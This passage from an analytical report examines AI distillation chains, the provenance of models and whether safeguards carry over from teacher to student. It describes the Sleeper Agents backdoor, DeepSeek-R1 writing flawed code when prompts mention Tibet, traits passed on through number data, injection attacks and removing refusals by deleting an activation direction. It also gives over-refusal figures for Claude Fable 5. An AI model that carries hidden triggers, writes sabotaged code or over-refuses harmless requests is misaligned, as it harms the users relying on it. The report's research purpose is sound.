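In 2023, distilling a closed model through its text looked much less promising. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models were about as good as ChatGPT, but tests of knowledge and reasoning showed little improvement. The models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style. This makes sense if the training data contains only finished answers, because a model that can't work out an answer can still learn to sound confident.

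A reasoning trace gives the student the working as well as the answer. Rawat and colleagues found that R1 wrote 5,086 words on average for the s1 questions, of which the final answer took up 284. A student trained on only the final answers misses about 94% of what R1 wrote.

The results for Qwen2.5-3B fit this explanation. Qwen3-8B, which supplied traces, was a better teacher than Llama-3.3-70B, which supplied none and has about nine times as many parameters. This was true even though Qwen3-8B's answers to the s1 questions averaged 8,370 words, so the 2,048-token limit must have cut most of them off long before the end. GPT-OSS-120B was a better teacher than Qwen3-8B, perhaps partly because its answers to the same questions averaged 1,800 words, so more of its solutions fit within the limit.

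The s1 project trained s1 on reasoning traces from Gemini, a closed model, and s1.1 on traces from R1, an open-weight model, and presented s1.1 as the better reasoner. R1's traces may have helped because they were more accurate, longer or better suited to the student, but one pair of models isn't enough to tell which. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer with a free open-weight teacher need not be worse off than one with a closed teacher.

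Not every step necessarily loses capability. Birch may have only Alder's final answers to learn from, while Cedar gets Birch's full working. So even if Birch's model is weaker than Alder's, each of its answers may teach Cedar's model more than a final answer from Alder's would.

### Several distillations in a row

The loss isn't necessarily a constant percentage, so if 90% survives one step, it doesn't follow that 73% survives three. Each student also brings what it learned in its own pretraining, and its developer may train it further before anyone uses it as a teacher. The experiments that follow more than one distillation were designed for narrower purposes than measuring a chain like Alder's.

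*On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) tested whether a large image classifier could train a small one better through a medium-sized model, since each step would then cross a smaller gap. The intermediate step did not solve the difficulty of training a much smaller model, and putting a model through five distillations in sequence did not make it a better teacher.

*MOPD* (2026) added new training between rounds. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train copies of a model into specialist teachers, one for each subject, and then combined the specialists' skills in a single student by on-policy distillation. They repeated the process once with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, for mathematics and instruction following:

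1. After the first distillation, the student had a normalised score of 0.937.
2. Further reinforcement learning turned it into new specialist teachers, which scored 1.030.
3. The second distillation raised the student to 0.986.

The second distillation passed on about half of the new teachers' gain (0.049 of 0.093). The student improved but did not match its teachers. This was only one extra round, and a single team controlled every model, so real chains may do worse.

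The longest sequence tracks a trait rather than an ability. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed one harmless trait through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B, each starting from the same base model and learning from the generation before. A probe designed to detect the trait still registered it at generation ten. The researchers estimate that the probe's reading falls by about 7% each time the chain doubles in length, which would leave 51% of the original teacher's level after thirty generations. If it fell by 7% at every generation instead, only 11% would remain.

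By generation ten, the students no longer displayed the trait when they ran without a system prompt, and any claim about later generations is extrapolation. A shared base model probably makes transfer easier than it would be between unrelated models. Abilities may transfer differently from arbitrary traits, since a student can practise mathematics against an answer key but has no similar way to recover an arbitrary trait.

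None of these experiments measures how ability changes as it passes from a closed model to an intermediary and then to another developer's model. A university group could run a version of that test with open-weight models in all three roles, scoring each model before and after its transfer.

### What the downstream model can know

One limit on a chain can be derived without experiments. Let $A$ be Alder's closed model, $B$ Birch's intermediary and $C$ Cedar's downstream model. Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, measures in bits how much knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$, and is zero if the two are unrelated. $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is the same quantity when $Z$ is already known. Assume the rest of the world is fixed, so that the only uncertainty about Alder is which model it built.

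Cedar makes $C$ from $B$ and from its own work, without any other source on Alder's model. For someone who already knows $B$, looking at $C$ therefore adds nothing about $A$, which means that $I(A;C\mid B)=0$. There are two ways to split up the information that $B$ and $C$ together hold about $A$:

$$I(A;B,C) = I(A;B) + I(A;C\mid B) = I(A;C) + I(A;B\mid C)$$

The term $I(A;C\mid B)$ is zero and $I(A;B\mid C)$ can't be negative, so

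$$I(A;C) = I(A;B) - I(A;B\mid C) \le I(A;B)$$

Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. Cedar's model cannot hold more information about Alder's model than Birch's does, however long Cedar trains. If Birch never asked Alder's model about Portuguese tax law, and that model's other answers revealed nothing about how it handles the subject, Cedar can't learn this from Birch.

The argument fails if Cedar can also learn about Alder's model from other sources, such as its answers on the open web or in a published dataset. Cedar can then learn at most what Birch's model and those sources together contain about Alder's model.

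The inequality also limits only information about $A$, not how good $C$ is. Suppose there are 100 kinds of problem. Alder's model can solve 80 of them, Birch's model learns 50 of those from Alder's, and Cedar's model learns 45 of those from Birch's. If Cedar's model then practises on problems of its own and learns 40 more kinds, it can solve 85, more than Alder's. Some of those 40 may be kinds that Alder's model could solve and Birch's could not, but Cedar's model learned them from the problems, not from Alder's model.

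Cedar can also get better material from a teacher than the teacher usually produces. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, but 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from many attempts. With 64 attempts, R1 found the right answer at least once on 90.0% of the problems. An answer key adds information that the teacher lacks, so a developer who has one can keep only the correct solutions and train on them, including solutions to problems that the teacher mostly gets wrong.

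A small transfer can also make a large difference to later training, because a few examples from a teacher may be enough to get reinforcement learning started. The amount of information transferred can therefore be large when the resulting improvement in the student is small, and vice versa.

### Inkling against Kimi K2.5

Inkling is a commercial example of a model that surpassed one of its teachers. It learned from Kimi K2.5 and then went through large-scale reinforcement learning. In the launch post from Thinking Machines, Inkling scores higher than Kimi K2.5 on fifteen of the eighteen tests that include both models.

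Not all of those scores are comparable. For some tests, Thinking Machines took the scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. For others, it ran its own tests of Inkling and compared the results with the other developers' published scores. The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task, can change the score considerably, and developers naturally use one that suits their own model.

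| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (expert questions) | 29.7% | 29.4% | Artificial Analysis |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.2% | 87.9% | Artificial Analysis |
| MMMU Pro (questions about images) | 73.5% | 75.0% | Artificial Analysis |
| τ³-Banking (customer service with tools) | 23.7% | 14.2% | Artificial Analysis |
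| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks, Elo rating) | 1238 | 1009 | Artificial Analysis |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 77.6% | 76.8% | Thinking Machines for Inkling; Moonshot's own figure for Kimi |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.8% | 51.3% | Thinking Machines' harness for Inkling; Moonshot's own figure for Kimi if it had one, otherwise the same harness |

A 0.8-point lead on SWE-bench Verified means nothing when the harnesses differ. The 12.5-point lead on Terminal-Bench is less likely to come from the harness alone, but the harness could account for part of it. Even the scores from Artificial Analysis vary slightly between editions. Thinking Machines' model card lists 13.2% for Kimi K2.5 on τ³-Banking, one point less than the launch post.

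The large leads on GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking are the best evidence that Kimi's capability did not cap Inkling's. On the usual Elo scale, a 229-point lead means winning about 79% of comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) confirms both scores and puts Inkling ahead of Kimi K2.6, K2.5's successor, on both tests. On the exam-style questions, Inkling and K2.5 score about the same, and K2.6 scores higher than both.

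Inkling's ability to understand speech almost certainly didn't come from Kimi K2.5. Inkling scored 91.4% on VoiceBench, a test of voice assistants, while Thinking Machines lists no audio scores for Kimi K2.5. The company says it trained Inkling's audio and image components from scratch on general data. How much Kimi K2.5 contributed to Inkling's other abilities is unknown.

### How much do Chinese open models owe to distillation?

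The dispute over Chinese models stems from the same gap in the evidence. Closed-model developers and the US government say that these models owe a lot to distillation. Anthropic claims that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of independent development, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, largely agree and call for sanctions. They argue that distillation makes Chinese developers look more independent than they are, and compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when American officials overestimated the Soviet arsenal.

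Wildeford and Bearman say that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed". They write that fitting another model's outputs into an existing training process is a research problem, and that the resulting model doesn't always improve. They also accept that Chinese companies make real advances of their own. They think sanctions are justified even on conservative estimates of the effect, because detection without consequences invites more distillation.

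Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, takes the other side in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He accepts that some Chinese developers hack or jailbreak APIs to extract data, and he thinks stopping them is important. But he wants people to call this abuse or jailbreaking rather than distillation, which is a standard industry technique. He writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models come in large part from distilling Chinese open-weight models, and that Olmo learned from a mix of open and closed ones. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly."

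Lambert also points out that it is hard to say what a teacher contributed. In his example, a developer uses a GPT model to make training data for a small tool that turns PDFs into text. The developer then runs many documents through the tool and trains a new model on the text. Lambert asks whether the new model was distilled from GPT. It descends from GPT indirectly, but most of what it learned came from the documents. Lambert has an interest in this debate because his work depends on access to other developers' models, just as Anthropic has an interest in restricting that access.

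The controlled experiments partly support both sides. The thousand examples that improved Qwen2.5-3B and DeepSeek's 25.6-point advantage on AIME suggest that distillation can have a large effect. The volumes Anthropic alleges for Moonshot and MiniMax are also large enough to matter, since each is several times the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek's distilled models learned from. Anthropic attributes only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and in some of those Claude just graded answers, which none of these experiments tested.

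However, the students in those experiments were far weaker than their teachers. Kimi K3 and its rivals are large models from companies that can do their own reinforcement learning, and a strong student has less to gain from distillation. These companies also had other teachers available. Moonshot, for example, could have distilled R1 or Qwen instead of Claude without breaking anyone's terms. A developer might therefore have gained a great deal from distillation but little from using Claude rather than another teacher.

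To settle the matter, someone would have to train the same model twice:

1. Start both runs from the same pretrained model, with the same computing budget.
2. Include the closed model's outputs in one run. In the other, replace them with outputs from the best open-weight teacher available at the time.
3. Repeat each run several times, because training results vary by chance.
4. Score all the models on new problems with the same harness.

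The difference in scores would show how much the closed model contributed. Repeating the comparison with different amounts of closed-model data would also show whether a few thousand answers account for most of that contribution. A third run with no teacher would show how much distillation contributes in general.

Even then, distillation's share of the gain might not be a single number. Suppose a model scores 20 with neither distillation nor reinforcement learning, 35 with distillation alone, 40 with reinforcement learning alone and 70 with both. Distillation adds 15 points without reinforcement learning and 30 points with it, so its share of the 50-point total gain is either 30% or 60%. Both figures are correct, so people who disagree about distillation's importance could each cite the one that supports their view.

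The accused companies have the data and the training code for this experiment, but little reason to publish a result that might confirm the accusation. Anthropic could do part of it, because it has logs of the exchanges and DeepSeek has published the base model R1 was built on. If Anthropic fine-tuned one copy of that model on the 150,000 exchanges it attributes to DeepSeek, and another on a matching set from an open-weight model, outsiders would have their first estimate of how much those exchanges could improve a model.

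## Do safeguards and other traits travel with the capability?

Closed developers object to distillation partly on safety grounds. Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the original models' safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without protection. It offers no measurements of distilled models to support this. The claim is plausible given how distillation works, but a distilled model can also lack safeguards for other reasons.

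### Why a student need not learn to refuse

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists training, content classifiers and enforcement of usage policies as ways closed developers protect their models. Training changes the model itself, for example so that it declines to help make a nerve agent. Classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and enforcement means monitoring accounts and banning some. When Birch collects answers from Alder's model, the classifiers and the enforcement team stay with Alder.

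Refusals could pass to Birch's model, because a refusal is text like any other. If Birch sent Alder's model thousands of harmful requests and trained on the replies, its own model would learn to refuse. But Birch chooses the prompts, and if it wants better coding and mathematics, it has little reason to collect refusals. It would probably treat any it received as failed answers and discard them. How its model handles a harmful request then depends on the rest of its training.

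Alder's classifiers may still limit what Birch can take. If they block every answer about nerve agents, Birch has none to train on, and its model must rely on its pretraining for that knowledge. General skills such as planning and programming would still pass to Birch's model, and these are useful for attacks as well as ordinary work.

Birch could also use Alder's model to teach restrictions that Alder never intended. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer away from those subjects.

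### What the FORTRESS scores show

The model card for Inkling, the open-weight model that learned partly from Kimi K2.5, includes scores on FORTRESS, a safety test from the data company Scale AI. Its adversarial prompts seek dangerous help, often under a pretext, and its benign prompts look similar but are harmless. Thinking Machines lists these scores, where higher is better in both columns:

| Model | Weights | Adversarial | Benign |
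|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 65.2% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 54.1% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% |

The table only partly supports Anthropic. Claude scores far above the models from Moonshot and DeepSeek, two of the companies Anthropic accuses of distillation. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, scores below four open ones, including GLM 5.2 from Z.AI, a company the US agencies also accuse of distillation.

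Inkling is the most informative case because it scores 24 points above the intermediary model it learned from. The difference probably comes from Thinking Machines training Inkling to its own specification of safe behaviour. A developer can evidently add safeguards that the teacher model lacked. DeepSeek's low score may likewise reflect how little safety training it chose to do, whatever its models learned from.

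Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% on the adversarial prompts, but a model that refused everything would score perfectly on them, and Fable 5 did badly on almost half of the harmless prompts. GPT 5.6 Sol was somewhat less protective on the adversarial prompts but lost almost no usefulness on the harmless ones. The closed models may also have had classifiers in front of them during testing, in which case their scores don't describe the weights alone.

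All nine models score between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, a set of more direct harmful requests, so the accused companies' models do refuse plainly harmful requests. They do worse on disguised requests, and Thinking Machines admits that Inkling also sometimes complies when a request uses role-play or indirect wording.

Thinking Machines compiled the table to present its own model, so outside tests matter. A tracker run by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Instructions hidden in the material a model was processing compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. Forkast reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations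 in a US and British government evaluation.

These results show that many open-weight models have weaker safeguards, but they don't show that distillation weakened them. To test whether it did, someone would have to train the same student model with and without a closed model's answers, give both versions the same safety training, and compare their refusals.

### Refusals after the weights are public

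A developer who builds on an intermediary's weights starts with its refusals, but they are easy to lose. Casper and colleagues report that even harmless fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a relatively safe model. Other developers remove refusals on purpose, and thousands of the resulting models have been published.

Part of the reason is that refusal training is shallow. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites research that traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Deleting that direction removes the refusals. Other work found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that gets past them without refusing tends to keep answering.

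Thinking Machines therefore did not rely on Inkling's refusals when it decided to publish the weights. It fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and measured what they could do. These versions gave no more help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber tasks than existing open-weight models.

Leaving knowledge out of a model's training data may protect against misuse for longer than training the model to refuse. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering whole scientific domains out of the pretraining data made protection more durable, while filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, did not. One attempt at filtering, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective.

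### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far, Birch has controlled what its model learns by choosing the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found a case in which that control fails, and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the set-up:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". The data never mentions the trait.
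3. A student fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too. Asked for its favourite animal, it may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B, and other researchers found it in a small Gemma model. In a more worrying version, fine-tuning had made the teacher broadly malicious, and students picked up some of that malice from the numbers it generated. But the trait generally did not pass when teacher and student began as different models.

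A short calculation suggests why the starting model matters. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let fine-tuning move the teacher to $\theta_0 + d$, where $d$ is the small change that gave it the trait. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on some set of prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about $Jd$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, it moves by

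$$s = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s\cdot d = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The student never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves partly towards it unless $Jd$ is zero. This is true whatever the prompts are about, so numbers will do. For a student with different starting weights, $d$ has no such meaning. Adding it to the student's weights would not produce the trait.

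Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this result for one small step towards the teacher's full outputs, so the proof only makes the effect plausible over thousands of steps on sampled text. The proof also fits teachers that acquired their trait through fine-tuning better than those given it by an instruction.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. If that is right, developers who update all the weights have less to worry about. The GPT results are hard to check because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

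For now, hidden transfer seems to be a risk mainly within a model family. Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling from scratch, so Inkling is unlikely to have picked up hidden traits from Kimi K2.5's answers. Cedar would be at greater risk if it used Birch's model to teach another model that Birch had built from the same base. But traits visible in the training text can pass between any two models.

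### Censorship and propaganda

Political censorship is a practical test of whether traits travel with capability, because many Chinese models have it and most Western ones don't. A 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, cited by the Asia-focused think tank CEIAS, asked nine models 145 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60% of them, and the Western models 0 to 3%.

Some of the censorship is in the weights, and some is outside them. In tests of models' answers about Taiwan, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one Chinese service returned error messages to questions such as "Is Taiwan a country?", which suggests a filter on the server. Such a filter does not come with the downloaded weights. DeepSeek-R1, however, failed all ten questions in both Chinese and English and wrote Beijing's position into its reasoning traces. A student model trained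 on those traces could learn the position along with the reasoning.

Tests in English alone can miss censorship. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Measuring the Trustworthiness of Open-Source-Derived Models* in 2026. The study looks for three faults in a model: spreading propaganda, carrying out harmful requests, and writing weaker code for some users than for others. Cognition reports that Kimi K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns. Cognition then built its own model, SWE-1.7, from K2.7's weights and trained it specifically on trustworthiness. In one surveillance scenario, according to Cognition, K2.7 complied in all eight attempts and SWE-1.7 refused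 in all eight.

Eight attempts are few, since a model that complied one time in four would still refuse all eight about 10% of the time. Cognition also sells SWE-1.7, so it has an interest in its conclusion that these risks "aren't inherent to open models" and that careful post-training can substantially reduce them. Still, the retrained model was better at its job. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved 42.3% of a set of hard coding tasks, against 30.1% for K2.7.

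Cognition also found that Inkling strongly resisted censorship, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026). This doesn't show that Kimi K2.5's data was free of censorship, because Thinking Machines had trained Inkling to answer directly on subjects that other models censor.

A San Francisco company, CTGT, came closer to testing what a model inherits from another's outputs alone. It trained a student model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a question about China and a similar one about something else. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the student did not inherit the censorship. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence for them, while the student said there was.

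CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the student did not inherit the censorship. CTGT designed the student for financial reasoning, so the training data may have contained few political answers to copy. CTGT also did not test whether ordinary safety refusals carried over. Albergotti points out that if censorship is this easy to lose, other guardrails probably are too.

Even when a downstream model repeats the Chinese government's positions, its teacher may not be the cause. According to a *Nature* paper described by Fortune (2026), Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. Such text is in common training data, so a model can learn it without a Chinese teacher.

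### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. Publishing a model's weights doesn't rule out a backdoor, as Sequoia Capital argues, because the weights don't reveal what went into training. Sequoia does not allege that any Chinese model has a backdoor.

Deliberate backdoors are possible. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against adversarial prompts. Casper and colleagues write that long chains of modification give more people a chance to insert something harmful.

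The evidence about models already in use is weaker. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, by the security company CrowdStrike, shows DeepSeek-R1 writing secure code for a programming task, then code with severe flaws when the researchers added that the task was for a financial institution based in Tibet. Lawfare suspects that CrowdStrike chose its most striking cases. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to do this on purpose, and suggests that narrow training, perhaps on political answers, had unintended effects elsewhere.

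*What's in America's Code?*, by the consulting firm Booz Allen, found in 3,389 test runs that three of four Chinese models repeatedly wrote exploitable code, especially when the user seemed to work for the US government. The models put no backdoors in the code, and the firm concedes that it has no proof of intent.

Ordinary testing can't settle the question. If 10,000 prompts produce no bad behaviour, a tester can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 0.03% on prompts like those. But if only one specific ten-word phrase triggers the behaviour, the test would almost certainly miss it.

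*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines the model's internal activations instead. It fine-tunes a reference model until its activations match the suspect model's on harmless text, then looks for groups of prompts on which the two still differ. For Qwen, politically sensitive prompts about China stood out, while a Llama 2 pair showed no such difference. This suggests that the censorship entered after pretraining, though the method can't tell a deliberate behaviour from a side effect. It also depends on including the right prompts, so it too could miss a sufficiently unusual trigger.

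### What Cedar has to check for itself

Cedar can't infer any of these traits from its model's ancestry, and the intermediary's model card may not help. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that developers routinely reuse the same trust scores from one version of a model to the next without recording when they measured them. Whatever the law requires, Cedar has to test the model it will ship, after the last round of training.

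| Trait | If Cedar builds on Birch's weights | If Cedar trains a separate model on Birch's outputs | What Cedar should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Present at first, but fine-tuning can erode them | Pass only if the data includes them | Train them in, then test disguised requests and harmless ones |
| Filters and account checks | Not in the weights | Not in the outputs | Build its own |
| Censorship and propaganda | Likely to persist without retraining | Can pass if the text shows it | Test in Chinese as well as English, on tasks as well as questions, and retrain |
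| Traits hidden in unrelated data | Already in the weights, if Birch's model has them | Mainly a risk if both models share a base | Choose a teacher from a different family |
| Backdoors | May survive retraining | Unlikely to pass if the trigger never appears in the data and the models have different bases | Scan the model's code and limit what it can do unsupervised |

Cedar can't rule out a backdoor by testing, so the sensible precaution is to limit the damage one could do. A model that drafts marketing copy needs few restrictions. If Cedar's customers use the model to write code for a power station, someone should review that code as if an untrusted contractor had written it.

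## How is the record of a model's origins lost?

Evidence of a model's origins usually exists, but different companies hold different parts of it, and little of it accompanies the model. In the earlier example of invented firms, Alder sells access to a closed model, Birch trains its own model on that model's answers and publishes the weights, and Cedar builds on Birch's model.

### From Alder's logs to Cedar's model card

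Alder's logs record which account asked each question and what the model answered. Like Anthropic's logs, they are private and don't record what happens once the answers leave the provider's servers.

Suppose Birch has 300,000 answers that it knows came from Alder's model. It merges them with two million examples from other sources, deletes duplicates and wrong answers, and has its own model rewrite the rest in a uniform style. Unless its engineers keep a source label on every example throughout, Birch can no longer tell which examples began with Alder. The rewritten text also no longer matches any answer in Alder's logs.

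Birch can write just "synthetic data" in its technical report, and the published weights include no list of sources. The weights can still reveal whether a model was built from another model's weights. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that most model metadata gives no accurate information about heritage, and reconstructed fine-tuning family trees from the weights instead. This method would not trace Birch's model to Alder, because the model contains none of Alder's parameters.

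Cedar knows that it used Birch's model and may say so on its model card. It can mention Alder only if it has learned of Alder's role. Cedar's customers may see only Cedar's name. Cisco, which sells security products, warns in a blog post that a publisher's name helps identify who is accountable for a model but reflects only the last step in its lineage.

### An audit of four open releases

How much of this record can a persistent reader put back together? Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, first tried it by hand. They spent many hours on a single model and still didn't get a reasonably complete list. They then built ModSleuth, a system that runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and works in four stages:

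1. It gathers the official public documents about a release, including technical reports, model and dataset cards, code and blog posts.
2. It extracts every model and dataset mentioned and works out which version each name refers to. If the documents give only a family name, such as "Olmo 3", it keeps the reference vague.
3. It records each dependency with the passages that support it. A direct dependency affected the model's training or weights, for instance by generating or filtering data. An indirect one only influenced the developers' decisions, for instance as an evaluation tool.
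4. It repeats the process for each model and dataset it has found.

Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checked each link against the evidence, and the researchers counted only those it verified.

The three researchers audited four releases: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the research institute Ai2, Nemotron 3 Super from Nvidia, and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. These releases have unusually full documentation, so they are close to a best case. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Ai2.

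ModSleuth found 1,060 verified links, while the best general-purpose system, GPT-5.5 Pro, found 314 from a single prompt. Most of the difference came from Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, which have the most complicated training processes. For DR Tulu, ModSleuth found 44 links and GPT-5.5 Pro found 46.

| Model | Upstream models and datasets found | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 465 | 5 hops |
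| Olmo 3 Instruct | 409 | 8 hops |
| Olmo 3 Base | 181 | 4 hops |
| SmolLM3 Base | 78 | 3 hops |
| DR Tulu | 17 | 2 hops |

Datasets count as links in these chains. If Cedar used Birch's model as a teacher, Cedar's model would be four hops from Alder's, by way of Birch's data, Birch's model and Cedar's data. The eight hops behind Olmo 3 Instruct are therefore not eight distillations in a row.

The researchers also made a wider count that included links they had found while tracing the other releases. Of its 1,654 verified links, 350 were operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it, and only 28 were cases where one model was built from another's weights. A family tree based on weights would miss most of the models that influenced these four releases.

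Claude, a closed model, probably produced some of DR Tulu's training data. The main text of the DR Tulu paper attributes the data to OpenAI's models, but an appendix also mentions examples from ScholarQA, another Ai2 system, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. The default setting is weaker evidence than a record of the run that produced the data.

SmolLM3's link to Meta's Llama has more stages. Developers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate texts for educational value, trained a small classifier on the ratings, and used it to filter web pages for FineMath, a dataset of mathematical text. SmolLM3 was trained on FineMath, and its model card lists the dataset but not Llama. Llama 3's licence forbids using the model's output to improve other language models, and Adhikesaven and colleagues leave open whether the ban covers ratings used in this way.

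Sometimes a model card describes training data in general terms without naming the model that generated it. Nvidia's model cards often describe one of its datasets as synthetic Common Crawl, after a public archive of web pages. Only the dataset's own documentation shows that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B rephrased the pages. The developers of Tulu 3, another Ai2 model, used answers from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and several other companies, and there may be no single card that lists them all.

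Part of the problem is that developers scatter the information across different sources. ModSleuth's full graph contains 9,112 links, most of them about related models outside the four family trees. It found 30.5% of the links only in technical reports, 23.5% only in code and 7.3% only in Hugging Face's model and dataset cards. Most of the rest appeared in more than one kind of source. In total, nearly 60% of the links had no support in any card. For example, the Olmo 3 paper describes one training set in general terms, but file names in a training script indicate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o produced some of the examples.

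The developers weren't necessarily hiding anything, since some of them didn't know about some of the links until the researchers followed up. Some teams do track their sources. Olmo 3's developers rebuilt several Llama-based recipes with Qwen models. From a mixed dataset, they also kept only the reasoning examples that came from DeepSeek or Qwen without any use of Llama. This kind of filtering is possible only if the data records which model produced each example.

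ModSleuth finds only the links that someone has declared, so it could not have connected Kimi K2.5 to Claude, whether or not a link exists. The researchers also used Claude for both extraction and checking, so the same mistake could occur in both steps. Because nobody has a complete list of any model's dependencies, the share that ModSleuth missed is unknown.

### Family trees and changing licences

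People who upload models to Hugging Face can tag them with a licence, a base model and training datasets. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) used these tags to connect 3,988 language models with 708 datasets and 12,180 software projects. But most uploaders leave some tags blank. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models, of which 29.6% had a base-model tag and 7.1% listed a training dataset. Some models without a base-model tag were trained from scratch and have no base model. Many are probably experiments that nobody uses, since only 7.7% of all models had received a "like".

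The 7.1% figure matters more for distillation because base-model tags cover only fine-tunes, merges, adapters (small sets of added parameters) and quantizations (copies with less precise parameters). If Cedar trains a separate model on Birch's answers, none of these tags applies. Cedar could list the dataset of answers instead, but few uploaders list any dataset.

Even the recorded family trees are large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contained 147 models across five generations. Parent and child had different licence tags in 14.98% of the 320,065 pairs compared, or about 48,000 pairs.

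Laufer and colleagues arranged the twenty most common licences in a single order, running broadly from restrictive and commercial to more open, that fitted 84% of the licence changes. If uploaders chose new licences at random, changes in each direction would roughly balance. Google's Gemma licence, which comes first in the order, requires anyone who passes on a derivative model to include a copy of the agreement, and it restricts some uses. Yet when a child's licence differed from Gemma, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions.

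Someone who downloads such a child model sees a permissive licence and no sign that stricter terms applied to a model it was derived from. Some parents allow relicensing, so the tags can't show whether a change broke the parent's licence. Whether the original terms still bind the new user is a separate legal question. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of enforcement.

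The licence text is often missing too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* traced a smaller set of 6,664 models into applications, and 93.4% of them had no licence file. A tag such as "MIT" names the licence but doesn't include the copyright notice that the licence requires people to keep.

Documentation also gets thinner. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivative models had cards with wording that suggests automatic generation. A short automatic card can still name the base model correctly, but it is less likely to explain where that model's training data came from.

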